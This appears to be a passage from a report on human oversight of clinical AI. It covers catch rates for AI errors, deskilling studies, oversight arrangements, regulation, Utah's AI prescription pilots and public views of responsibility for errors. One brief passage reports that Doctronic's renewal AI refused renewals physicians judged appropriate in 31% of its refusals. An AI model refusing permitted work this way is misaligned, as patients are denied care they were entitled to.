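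It's hard to say how often doctors catch errors in AI-drafted notes, because most of the available figures come from those same doctors. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered the scribe safe as long as they examined each note before submitting it, but the study measured safety by having them audit their own notes. The 19 potentially serious errors that Taylor and colleagues reported from Davis are just as hard to interpret without knowing what share of such errors the physicians noticed. They would have missed about 13 more at a 60% detection rate, but only about two at 90%.

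### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The more accurate an AI tool is, the more reason a doctor has to doubt herself when she disagrees with it. Suppose she is right 90% of the time working alone, each question has only two possible answers, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she will be right in 69% of their disagreements. That falls to 32% if the AI is right 95% of the time, and to about 8% if it is right 99% of the time.

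A doctor who knows that an AI is 99% accurate and has no other information should defer to it every time. She will make fewer mistakes overall but never catch an AI error. So doctors who defer to good software aren't necessarily lazy, and telling them to trust their own judgement more could easily lead them to override correct answers more often than they catch errors.

In practice, the doctor also knows whether she is sure or only guessing, and she can look at the scan again, order another test or ask a colleague. A sensible doctor would defer to the AI when she was guessing and investigate when she was sure. This only works if she can tell the two apart, and new evidence can easily shake a correct opinion. Some of the physicians in Chanda's study abandoned correct answers after reading the sources.

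Rare errors also give doctors little practice at catching them. A doctor who reviews 20 outputs a day from software that is wrong 1% of the time will meet about one error a week. If she misses it, she may never find out, because the patient may recover anyway or see someone else. A cardiologist will quickly learn that an AI scribe confuses drug names if it does so every morning, but she'll learn much less about a mistake it makes twice a year.

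A conscientious doctor may also stop checking carefully, because after many weeks of correct outputs she has learned that checking rarely finds an error. She could gradually become the doctor some patients fear, who signs without reading.

Few experiments reproduce these conditions. The AI was wrong in 30% of the cases in Dratsch's main set and in half of the cases that the misled physicians in Pakistan saw. Doctors who see an error every few minutes may grow suspicious and catch more than they would at work. But their mistakes in an experiment don't hurt anyone, so they may also take less care than they would with a real patient. It is therefore uncertain how well the catch rates in these studies reflect what happens in a clinic.

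### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

A doctor can find what the AI missed only if she can do the task without it. The study that raised the most concern about this ability was on colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can highlight possible ones on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

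Sánchez describes how Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after, when doctors had it for some patients. All 19 doctors were experienced. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations without AI before the software arrived and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

Differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the examinations without AI, and the mix of patients having them may have changed once others were having AI-assisted ones. The season or some other change at the centres could also have contributed. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary, calls for caution in interpreting the result. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* suggests that doctors may come to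 depend on the software, but says it's unclear whether their focus or eye movements have changed.

A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before using the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their rate afterwards was no better than before.

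The Norwegian result is fairly strong evidence against a large loss. Budzyń's team estimated that exposure to AI cut the odds of finding an adenoma by 31%. Pedersen's figures for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, so a fall as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, at least for polyps of this size. But the Norwegian trial didn't count smaller polyps, and in an earlier trial AI's gains came from adenomas under 10 mm, including those of 5 mm or less. If doctors come to rely on the software mainly for the smallest polyps, the Norwegian trial could have missed the effect.

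The two studies also differed in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software, while the Polish doctors worked without it during a period when their centres used it routinely. Doctors who switch back and forth may relax their attention more than doctors who know the software has been removed permanently. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they had little reason to depend on it.

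Neither study followed doctors for decades or looked at doctors who had learned the task with AI from the start. Doctors trained this way matter more in the long run, because they may never acquire the skill that the Polish doctors seemed to be losing.

### What helps doctors notice errors

The most obvious remedy is for doctors to reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. They then have something to compare it with, and the AI can't influence their first look. Some radiology departments already work this way, but there is little direct evidence that it helps doctors catch errors.

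In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own. They gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 that listed where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with theirs. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

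This result doesn't show that seeing the AI first helps doctors catch its mistakes. The AI alone scored 87%, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. Everett and colleagues didn't plant any errors. With a less accurate AI, the order that did better here might have done worse.

They also found that having the physician judge first may influence the AI. In a sample of cases where the physician had answered first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI was apparently adopting the physician's ideas. If it also adopts the physician's mistakes, the two will agree and neither will catch the other's error. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore has to keep the physician's answer from the AI as well.

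The physicians in Chanda's study all answered before seeing CORA's answer, and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA contradicted them. Some might have given up more if they had seen CORA's answer at the start, but the study didn't test this. Judging first lets a doctor notice a conflict, but it does much less to help her decide which answer is right.

A warning about the particular case is more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, describes a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. As in the trial in Pakistan, they diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic light showing how far to trust each recommendation.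 They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half.

Three other language models produced the traffic light ratings, so other AI did part of the checking. This should work well for errors that researchers planted in one model's answers, because the other models are unlikely to make the same ones. It may work less well for mistakes that language models tend to share, such as repeating outdated advice that was in all of their training data. The trial also can't show whether the physicians needed the general accuracy figure or only the traffic light.

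Telling second readers whose work they are checking may also help them catch errors. In half of the cases, Sossavi and colleagues told second readers whether the first reader was AI or a radiologist. The second readers reportedly corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors in those cases and 13.6% when they didn't know.

Explanations of AI results have not reliably helped clinicians catch errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing what the AI had based its result on did not remove the effect. It also cites a study in which explanations containing errors made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis. Experience with CORA's citations suggests that newer language models haven't solved this problem. To catch an error, a doctor needs the explanation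 to look less convincing when the answer is wrong, but AI can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

### When clinicians and AI do better together

Most of these experiments focus on cases where the AI is wrong, which makes working with AI look worse than it is. In everyday use, most outputs are right, and the AI also helps clinicians avoid mistakes. After seeing CORA's answers, the physicians in Chanda's study corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

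Having a doctor check a good AI's answers doesn't reliably improve them. CORA was right on 168 (87.5%) of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated its sources. Physicians using CORA scored 82.6%, although on a larger set of questions. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians must have rejected a lot of good advice or never asked for it. Everett and colleagues got better results on the same cases with a system designed for collaboration, but their physicians still didn't outperform the AI.

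These were all written cases, in which someone had already chosen the relevant facts. In practice, a doctor has to find those facts by examining the patient and asking the right questions. An AI that scores 92% on written cases may do much worse without a doctor to gather the facts.

A pharmacist and AI together were better at finding prescribing errors than either one alone. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested them on 91 errors in 16 specialties. Together they caught 61% of the errors, and for errors that could cause serious harm, they were 1.5 times as accurate as a pharmacist alone. However, 43% of the problems they flagged weren't real. The pharmacist and the AI were looking for other people's mistakes, so the study doesn't show how well pharmacists catch the AI's.

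Sánchez suggests that combining clinicians with AI works best when the AI's output is easy to check. A radiologist can check a highlighted spot on a mammogram just by looking at it, but to check a proposed diagnosis she has to think through the whole case again. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results, since the clearest benefits come from breast screening and colonoscopy.

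The largest trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. AI reduced the reading workload by 44%.

MASAI also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some of these are tumours that were visible on the mammogram but missed by both the AI and the radiologist. If radiologists had been overlooking many more cancers because the AI hadn't marked them, as the ten readers in the eye-tracking study did, the interval cancer rate should have been higher with AI. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

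## Forms of oversight and what each can deliver

Human oversight can mean any arrangement by which people check, correct or stop an AI tool. Its effect on a patient's care depends on who checks, what they check and when. In the Swedish trial, radiologists still looked at every woman's mammogram. A hospital might also say that humans oversee its AI if a doctor opens only the cases the software flags as uncertain, or if a committee reviews error rates twice a year.

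### Six arrangements

The most familiar form of oversight is sign-off, in which a clinician must approve each AI note, message or recommendation before anyone acts on it. She usually has the patient's record to check it against, and whatever time her schedule leaves, which may be a few seconds. Her signature doesn't show whether she opened the scan. She can't catch an error that produces no output, such as a sepsis alert that never fires, or an error that depends on a fact missing from the record.

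A hospital can save a clinician time by having her review only flagged cases. The software flags cases where its confidence is low, or those that meet a preset rule, such as the patient taking a particular drug. She can then spend longer on each one. But unless a rule flags them, she won't see the cases the software gets wrong with high confidence, such as a lung scan it cleared despite a tumour.

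In an independent reading, the clinician records her own conclusion before seeing the AI's result. Many of the German patients in Karger's study wanted their radiologists to do this. It takes as long as reading the scan without AI, and it doesn't help with a tumour that neither she nor the software can detect. She may also abandon a correct conclusion once she sees that the AI's result differs.

Later review, in which a clinician reads the conversation and the AI's proposals when she has time, suits software that questions patients by itself. She can still change the decision if she reads them before the patient receives any advice, but once a prescription has gone to the pharmacy, she can only try to limit the damage. Either way, she has to work mostly from the patient's answers to questions the software selected.

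In an audit, a clinician or an outside evaluator checks a sample of past cases. Auditors can spend an hour on each case and look up what happened to the patient. However, they don't catch errors in cases outside the sample, and they may catch errors within it too late to help the patient.

Finally, a hospital or regulator can monitor results across all patients and withdraw a tool that performs badly. This monitoring will not reveal a single wrong dose, but it is the only one of the six arrangements that could readily have exposed the algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were.

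The arrangements meet patients' five demands to different extents:

| Arrangement | Makes the final decision | Verifies the output | Fits it to the individual | Watches over care | Answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on each output | Yes | Only if she checks other evidence | If she knows the patient | No | Yes |
| Review of flagged cases | Flagged cases only | Flagged cases only | Flagged cases only | No | Clearly only for flagged cases |
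| Independent reading first | Yes | Yes | If she knows the patient | No | Yes |
| Later review, before advice goes out | Yes | Partly, from the transcript | Partly | No | Yes |
| Audit of samples | No | Sampled cases, afterwards | No | No | The organisation, at best |
| Institutional monitoring | No | Overall results only | No | No | The organisation, at best |

All six forms of oversight are ways of checking software, so none of them replaces a nurse who notices that a patient is getting worse. A hospital that cuts nursing staff because its AI has good oversight would be removing that protection.

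Audits can also miss more than their organisers expect. Suppose software issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, 10 of them wrong, and a doctor checks a random 100. Even if she recognises every error she sees, she will find only one a month on average, and none in about a third of months. If an update doubles the number of errors to 20, her next sample still has a 39% chance of containing one or none. It could take her months to notice that errors had doubled, though she would soon notice a much larger increase.

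### A trial of later review

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested physician review after the patient's chat with g-AMIE, a system Google built on its Gemini language model. g-AMIE asks patients about their symptoms and history by text, but it must not give them a diagnosis or personal medical advice. Another AI program screens each reply for such advice before the patient sees it. After the chat, g-AMIE writes a note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads and edits both alongside the full transcript, then either sends the message or arranges to follow up with the patient.

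Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. Each case went to g-AMIE, to one of 20 primary care physicians early in their careers, and to one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, these clinicians had to take a history without giving advice. Another 20 physicians, who were more experienced, reviewed the resulting notes without knowing whether a person or AI had written them, and 19 others rated the results.

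g-AMIE did better than both groups of clinicians on most measures. It covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups. Raters gave favourable marks for overall quality, including the reviewer's edits and decision, to 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases. The figures were 35.0% for the early-career physicians and 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

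The reviewing physicians sent g-AMIE's message to the patient in 93.3% of cases, sometimes after editing it, but raters considered their decision appropriate in only half of the cases. Raters most often objected that the physicians hadn't edited the note properly. The physicians' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses better in four of the 60 cases and worse in 13.

These counts don't show that patients would be safer without the reviewer, since one important correction could outweigh several small losses. Reviewers also often added advice on when a patient needed more urgent care, which a rating of the diagnosis wouldn't measure. But the result fits the break-even calculation, since g-AMIE's diagnoses were usually right before review.

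Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, so an hour of consultations would become about 36 minutes of review. This saving is substantial, but the reviews still took much longer than the quick glance that a patient might imagine or a hospital might budget for. The comparison is also across two studies, both of which used typed conversations. Doctors may well be faster when they talk to patients, which would make the saving smaller.

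More than a third of the important warning signs never came up in g-AMIE's chats. A reviewer can read the transcript carefully and still not know whether the patient has been coughing blood, because nobody asked. If she notices the gap and contacts the patient, she loses some of the time she saved.

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't reproduce normal practice and probably underestimates clinicians, who rarely take a history by text without giving any advice. The actors also answered from a script, whereas a real patient may forget a medicine or misunderstand a question. The researchers told the reviewing physicians to act as though they were responsible for the outcome, but no one could be harmed. The study is good evidence that later review is workable, but much weaker evidence of how many errors it would catch in a clinic.

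### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has some of the most explicit rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the AI, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital also has to monitor the system and suspend its use if it appears dangerous.

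Under the EU AI Act, AI that is a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage.

Neither article requires a clinician to check every output. The Act ties the amount of oversight to the risk, so a hospital could probably comply in some cases with trained staff who can override the software and a team that monitors its results. A patient who hears that European law guarantees human oversight may expect much more than this.

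In the United States, a clinician's ability to check the software helps determine whether the FDA regulates it. Under federal law and the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, which the agency revised in January 2026, some software that gives clinicians recommendations is not a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption, even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

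This condition concerns whether the doctor could check the recommendation, not whether she has time to or does. It also doesn't ensure that the recommendation's basis is complete. The dosing software that never received a patient's latest kidney test could show the doctor exactly which older result it used, and she could review that basis and find nothing wrong.

State laws come closer to regulating the review itself. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices produce with generative AI. These messages must include a notice that AI generated them and instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

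AB 3030 therefore encourages review without requiring it. Under the law, a patient who gets a reviewed message may never learn that AI drafted it, although most US adults say they want to be told. Anyone outside the clinic would also find it hard to know whether the provider compared the draft with the record or only skimmed it.

Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record. They must review all records created with AI, following the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and tell patients that they use AI. This is much closer to what patients ask for, though a doctor can review a note and still miss a wrong dose.

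### Prescribing before a doctor has checked

Utah is testing whether doctors can gradually stop checking each case. In January 2026, it agreed to let Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The state will not enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company as long as it keeps to the contract, according to Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter from the Utah Department of Commerce's licensing division and AI office, describes the state's terms for prescription renewals by AI. The AI can renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. It has to ask about side effects and allergies, check for drug interactions and pass complicated cases to a physician. Patients and pharmacists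 can also ask for a physician's review.

Doctronic was the first of several such services. In October 2026, Utah also let Nolla Health's app prescribe acne creams and gels, including to patients who have never used them. At the start of both pilots, a physician checks every prescription before it goes out. The numbers below come from Healthesystems for Doctronic and from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) for Nolla.

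| Phase | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients: review before the prescription goes out | First 100 patients: review before the prescription goes out |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients: review afterwards | Next 400 patients: weekly review afterwards |
| 3 | Random samples | At least 10% of prescriptions, checked monthly |

Accounts of the Doctronic pilot differ on how much review clinicians provide. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would mean far more review before issuance than a total of 250 patients would. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of only 10% of cases. The state's letter says that in phase two clinicians must review prescriptions soon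 after they are issued, and it mentions sampling only in phase three. A Utah patient trying to find out whether a doctor would see her renewal could easily get the wrong answer.

Fierce Healthcare also reports Doctronic's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

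The 97% figure favors the AI because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Nolla has to reach 95% agreement before physicians reduce their checks, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic would meet the same target if approval from either physician counted as agreement, but not on the first physician's opinion alone.

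The physicians were also Doctronic's own, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new heart drug, neither the AI nor the reviewer would necessarily know about it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the AI should need access to the patient's existing health record. It compares the information available in the pilot with what prescribers normally have when they renew a drug. This is a fair comparison, because doctors don't always have a complete record either.

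The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, lists better record requirements and outside checking of the data among the improvements to the pilot. It also reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That would be reassuring if the cases were mainly matters of judgement, but less so if the AI missed a fact, because two clinicians who read the same incomplete history can easily agree on the wrong answer.

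Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases where it refused a renewal. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. This would spare some patients an unnecessary call with a doctor, but it would also move them out of the group a physician sees and into one that physicians mostly don't see by phase three. The phase one results would then come from a more cautious system than the one patients were using.

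The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months into the pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents. A security test had found ways to misuse the system, though the state thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The state did not yet have good evidence of benefits. Physicians were still approving every request, so the lack of incidents is evidence about the AI and its reviewers together. After seven months, the pilot was still in phase one, so it had not yet shown what happens once requests no longer need a physician's approval.

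KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the program, and that the board's chair had said in March he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths". The state refused, mainly because a physician still reviewed every refill, which will no longer be the case once phase two begins.

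Utah's agreement does not bind the federal government. But the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### How much a short trial can prove

Nolla's conditions for reducing review are stricter than Doctronic's in some ways. Holland & Knight reports that two physicians review each prescription in the first phase, and that the app must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient who shouldn't have the drug and needs a physician. HealthDay adds that a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews, so Nolla's results will be checked more independently than Doctronic's early results were.

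However, the first phase covers only 100 patients. If an event doesn't happen in *n* cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for its true rate is about 3/*n*. So even if clinicians find no serious errors in 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. With 500 patients, the limit falls to about 0.6%.

The evidence on hard stops is even more limited, because only unsuitable patients can trigger one. If 10 of the first 100 patients are unsuitable and the app catches all 10, it could still be missing up to about a quarter of such patients. The state could get much better evidence by first testing the app on several hundred invented patients who shouldn't have the drug. This wouldn't put anyone at risk, although invented patients may be easier to recognise as unsuitable than real ones.

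Weak evidence matters less for acne cream than for most medicines. Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to HealthDay. A patient will usually notice these, stop using the cream and message the app's physician. A patient whose blood pressure drug is slowly harming her kidneys may notice nothing for months, so a successful acne pilot would not show that the same schedule of checks is safe for other drugs.

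In the acne pilot, clinicians can also be accountable for prescriptions they haven't checked, which patients may not expect. Each prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it. A patient in Liège wanted a physician behind the AI, but by phase three, about 90% of Nolla's patients could have a prescription in the name of a physician who had never looked at their case.

### Checking every case or testing the system

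The best argument for checking every case is that it can protect the patient being treated. If a monitoring team discovers in June that software has been giving wrong doses since March, the hospital can fix the software but can't undo the harm. A clinician can also notice things that nobody thought to test for. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, the physician and legal scholar Daniel Aaron gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash when renewing a prescription, so the clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

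Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected to Utah's approach in a letter to the AI office, warning that pilots like this make human review "episodic rather than continuous". This accurately describes phase three. The objection is serious for anyone who thinks each patient is owed a clinician's attention, but less so for someone who mainly wants the fewest possible errors.

Checking every case takes a great deal of clinicians' time, which some places may not have. An executive at Intermountain Health, one of Utah's largest health systems, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). He was speaking at the launch of the state's new AI pilots, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. Still, if a patient has to wait three weeks for a doctor to approve a routine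 refill, she may run out of her medicine. An assessment of per-case review has to count the harm from such delays as well as the errors the review prevents.

When software is very accurate, a clinician's check may add more errors than it removes. The hospital might then do better to spend that time testing the software.

Before a hospital uses a tool, testers can run it on thousands of past cases with known diagnoses. They can count the cancers it missed, including those where it gave no warning, and compare the results for different groups of patients. When they find a fault, the developer can correct it for every future patient. A clinician who catches the same fault usually corrects it for one patient, unless she has an easy way to report it.

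But testing and monitoring only work when done well, and at present they often aren't. The FDA had authorised more than 1,451 AI devices by the end of 2025, but no single US agency follows a tool from approval through its years of use. Conteh and colleagues found that tools' performance in hospitals did not consistently match the results behind their approval, that continuous surveillance was underused, and that analyses of bias in particular groups were missing. They also found large differences in hospitals' capacity to govern AI, so a small rural hospital that is short of doctors may also be short of people who can monitor software.

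Monitoring also requires the hospital to find out whether the AI's results were correct. A radiology department can compare them with later biopsies, but only for patients who had a biopsy. A man whose cancer the software missed may be diagnosed two years later at another hospital, and the first hospital may never hear about it. If the hospital instead counts how often clinicians disagree with the AI, as the Utah pilots have mostly done so far, it will overlook the errors that clinicians also miss.

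A hospital therefore shouldn't drop per-case review just because a tool is accurate on average. It would also need to know that the remaining errors do little harm and are noticed quickly, and that patients can easily reach a clinician when something seems wrong. Decisions about acne creams plausibly meet these conditions, but lung scans don't, because a missed tumour can do grave harm and the patient feels nothing at first. For scans, it makes sense to keep a radiologist reading each one, preferably before seeing the AI's result, at least until much larger trials show that patients do as well without this review.

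A hospital that keeps per-case review still has to test whether the review works. Where patients have agreed, it could have a second clinician compare 50 signed AI notes a month with recordings of the visits and count the errors the first clinician missed. If the second clinician keeps finding wrong doses and omitted allergies, the hospital will know that its doctors need more time, better tools or a different arrangement.

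## Who is held responsible when an AI error gets through

Some AI errors will reach patients however well a hospital tests its review process. Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever. Software reads his chest X-ray and reports nothing abnormal. The radiologist sees that result, looks at the X-ray herself and also reports that it is clear. But he has pneumonia in the part of the lung behind the heart, where it is hard to see. The emergency doctor sends him home without antibiotics. Three days later he comes back with sepsis and survives, but with permanent kidney damage.

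If the man asks who was responsible, he could be asking at least five different things, and each may have a different answer.

### Five questions about one missed pneumonia

The patient may want to know what caused the harm. The software and the radiologist both contributed if a correct result from either would have got him antibiotics. The emergency doctor may have contributed too, since she could have treated him based on his symptoms alone. The manager who had radiologists see the software's result first may also have contributed, because a result showing no problem can make them search less carefully. Causal responsibility covers all of these contributions, whether or not anyone did anything wrong.

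He may instead be asking whose job it was to find the pneumonia. Reading the X-ray was the radiologist's job, even after the software had read it. The software contributed to the harm but had no duty to him, because only people and organisations can owe duties.

Whoever is accountable for an error has to explain what happened and bear the consequences. This could be the head of radiology, who never saw the X-ray but runs the department and can find out how the software and the radiologist both missed the same thing.

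Blame requires a fault. If a radiologist looked carefully and most of her colleagues would also have missed a patient's pneumonia, she failed at her task but did nothing that deserves resentment. But if a manager had cut the time for each X-ray to 30 seconds after radiologists warned him that they would miss things, the patient could reasonably blame the manager more than the radiologist.

Finally, liability is about who must pay. In England, the man would normally claim against the NHS trust that runs the hospital. If the radiologist was negligent, the trust would have to compensate him even if its managers had done everything right.

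Conteh and colleagues found that work on hospital AI often confuses legal liability with the duties of clinicians, hospitals and developers. In one study they reviewed, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lung, but it remained unclear who was accountable for 12 missed diagnoses.

Patients can also get one of these things without the others. *The struggle against perceived negligence* describes patients harmed in Norwegian hospitals, where a public scheme can compensate them without a lawsuit. Few of those interviewed had received an apology or a detailed explanation, and none had met the staff involved to clarify what happened. These cases weren't about AI, but the man with pneumonia could easily end up in the same position, and might receive a settlement without ever learning that software had read his X-ray first.

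### Whom the public holds responsible

Most people hold more than one party responsible if a survey lets them. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 76% of patients thought the hospital should be accountable for a misdiagnosis, 70% the radiologist and 55% the software's developer. These figures add up to 201%, so patients named about two of the three on average.

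*Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging* (Agarwal, Salami and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 146 UK adults in 2022 and 2023 about the use of AI in children's scans. 75% agreed that the hospital should be responsible if AI worked without a doctor or nurse and made a mistake. The statement mentioned only the hospital, so the result doesn't show how many would have preferred to hold the developer responsible. It also described a case with no clinician, whereas a radiologist was supposed to catch the mistake on the man's X-ray.

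Patients' medical history may affect whom they hold responsible for an AI error that a clinician approved. *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* asked patients whom they would hold accountable if AI missed a cancer. Those with a previous abnormal mammogram had 71% higher odds of choosing the hospital or the radiologist who endorsed the result, rather than the developer or everyone together. They may have been thinking of the people who handled their own results. Earlier survey research in the United States found that majorities of both the public and physicians would hold the physician responsible, though physicians were more likely than the public to include the developer and the hospital.

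*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two vignette experiments that tested whether the doctor's part in an error changes how people judge it, which surveys like these can't easily show. In the first experiment, 299 participants, nearly all from the UK, considered a harmful event that involved AI alone, a physician alone, or both. They rated how responsible the hospital was and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action.

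Participants held the hospital most responsible when AI had acted alone, with an average rating of 5.80, compared with 5.10 when a physician and AI had worked together and 4.67 when a physician had acted alone. The gap between AI alone and a physician alone was fairly large, at about 0.7 standard deviations. Complaints and legal action followed the same order. But whether AI, a physician, or both had acted explained only about 9% of the variation in these responsibility ratings, so participants disagreed a lot even about the same event.

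The second experiment had 602 participants, mostly from the UK and the US, and divided collaboration between physician and AI into three types. Cambridge Judge Business School, where one of the researchers works, explains them. In autonomous collaboration, the AI does the main task and the physician provides only limited oversight. In sequential collaboration, the AI produces a result, which the physician reviews or builds on. In interactive collaboration, the physician makes her own assessment and combines it with the AI's.

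| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Only interactive collaboration clearly helped the hospital. It lowered the responsibility rating by 0.72 points (about half a standard deviation) compared with AI alone, almost to the level for a physician alone. It also made complaints less likely. The drop in legal action was smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

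Sequential review did not differ significantly from AI alone on any of the three measures. Its ratings were slightly lower on all three, so it may have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. But participants evidently gave the hospital little credit for the review.

In the pneumonia case, a radiologist doing a sequential review might check only the areas the software has flagged. In an interactive review, she would also read the whole X-ray and weigh the software's result against her own opinion. The man's kidney damage would be the same either way, but people seem to care how the doctor was involved, much as Karger's patients wanted radiologists to form their own opinion of each scan.

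The ratings don't show what participants thought of the physician, because all three measures were about the hospital. If a closely involved physician makes the hospital look less responsible, participants may have shifted some of that responsibility to her. People's lower tolerance for AI's mistakes may also explain part of the difference between AI and physicians. Swedish women also expressed this lower tolerance in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*.

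Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. This is reasonable advice if the collaboration is real, but participants were responding to a description. A hospital could also describe a radiologist's quick glance as collaboration, and it might then receive fewer complaints without catching more errors.

### When overriding the AI counts against the doctor

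If the software had found the man's pneumonia and the radiologist had dismissed its warning, her mistake and his injury would be the same, but a jury might treat her much more harshly.

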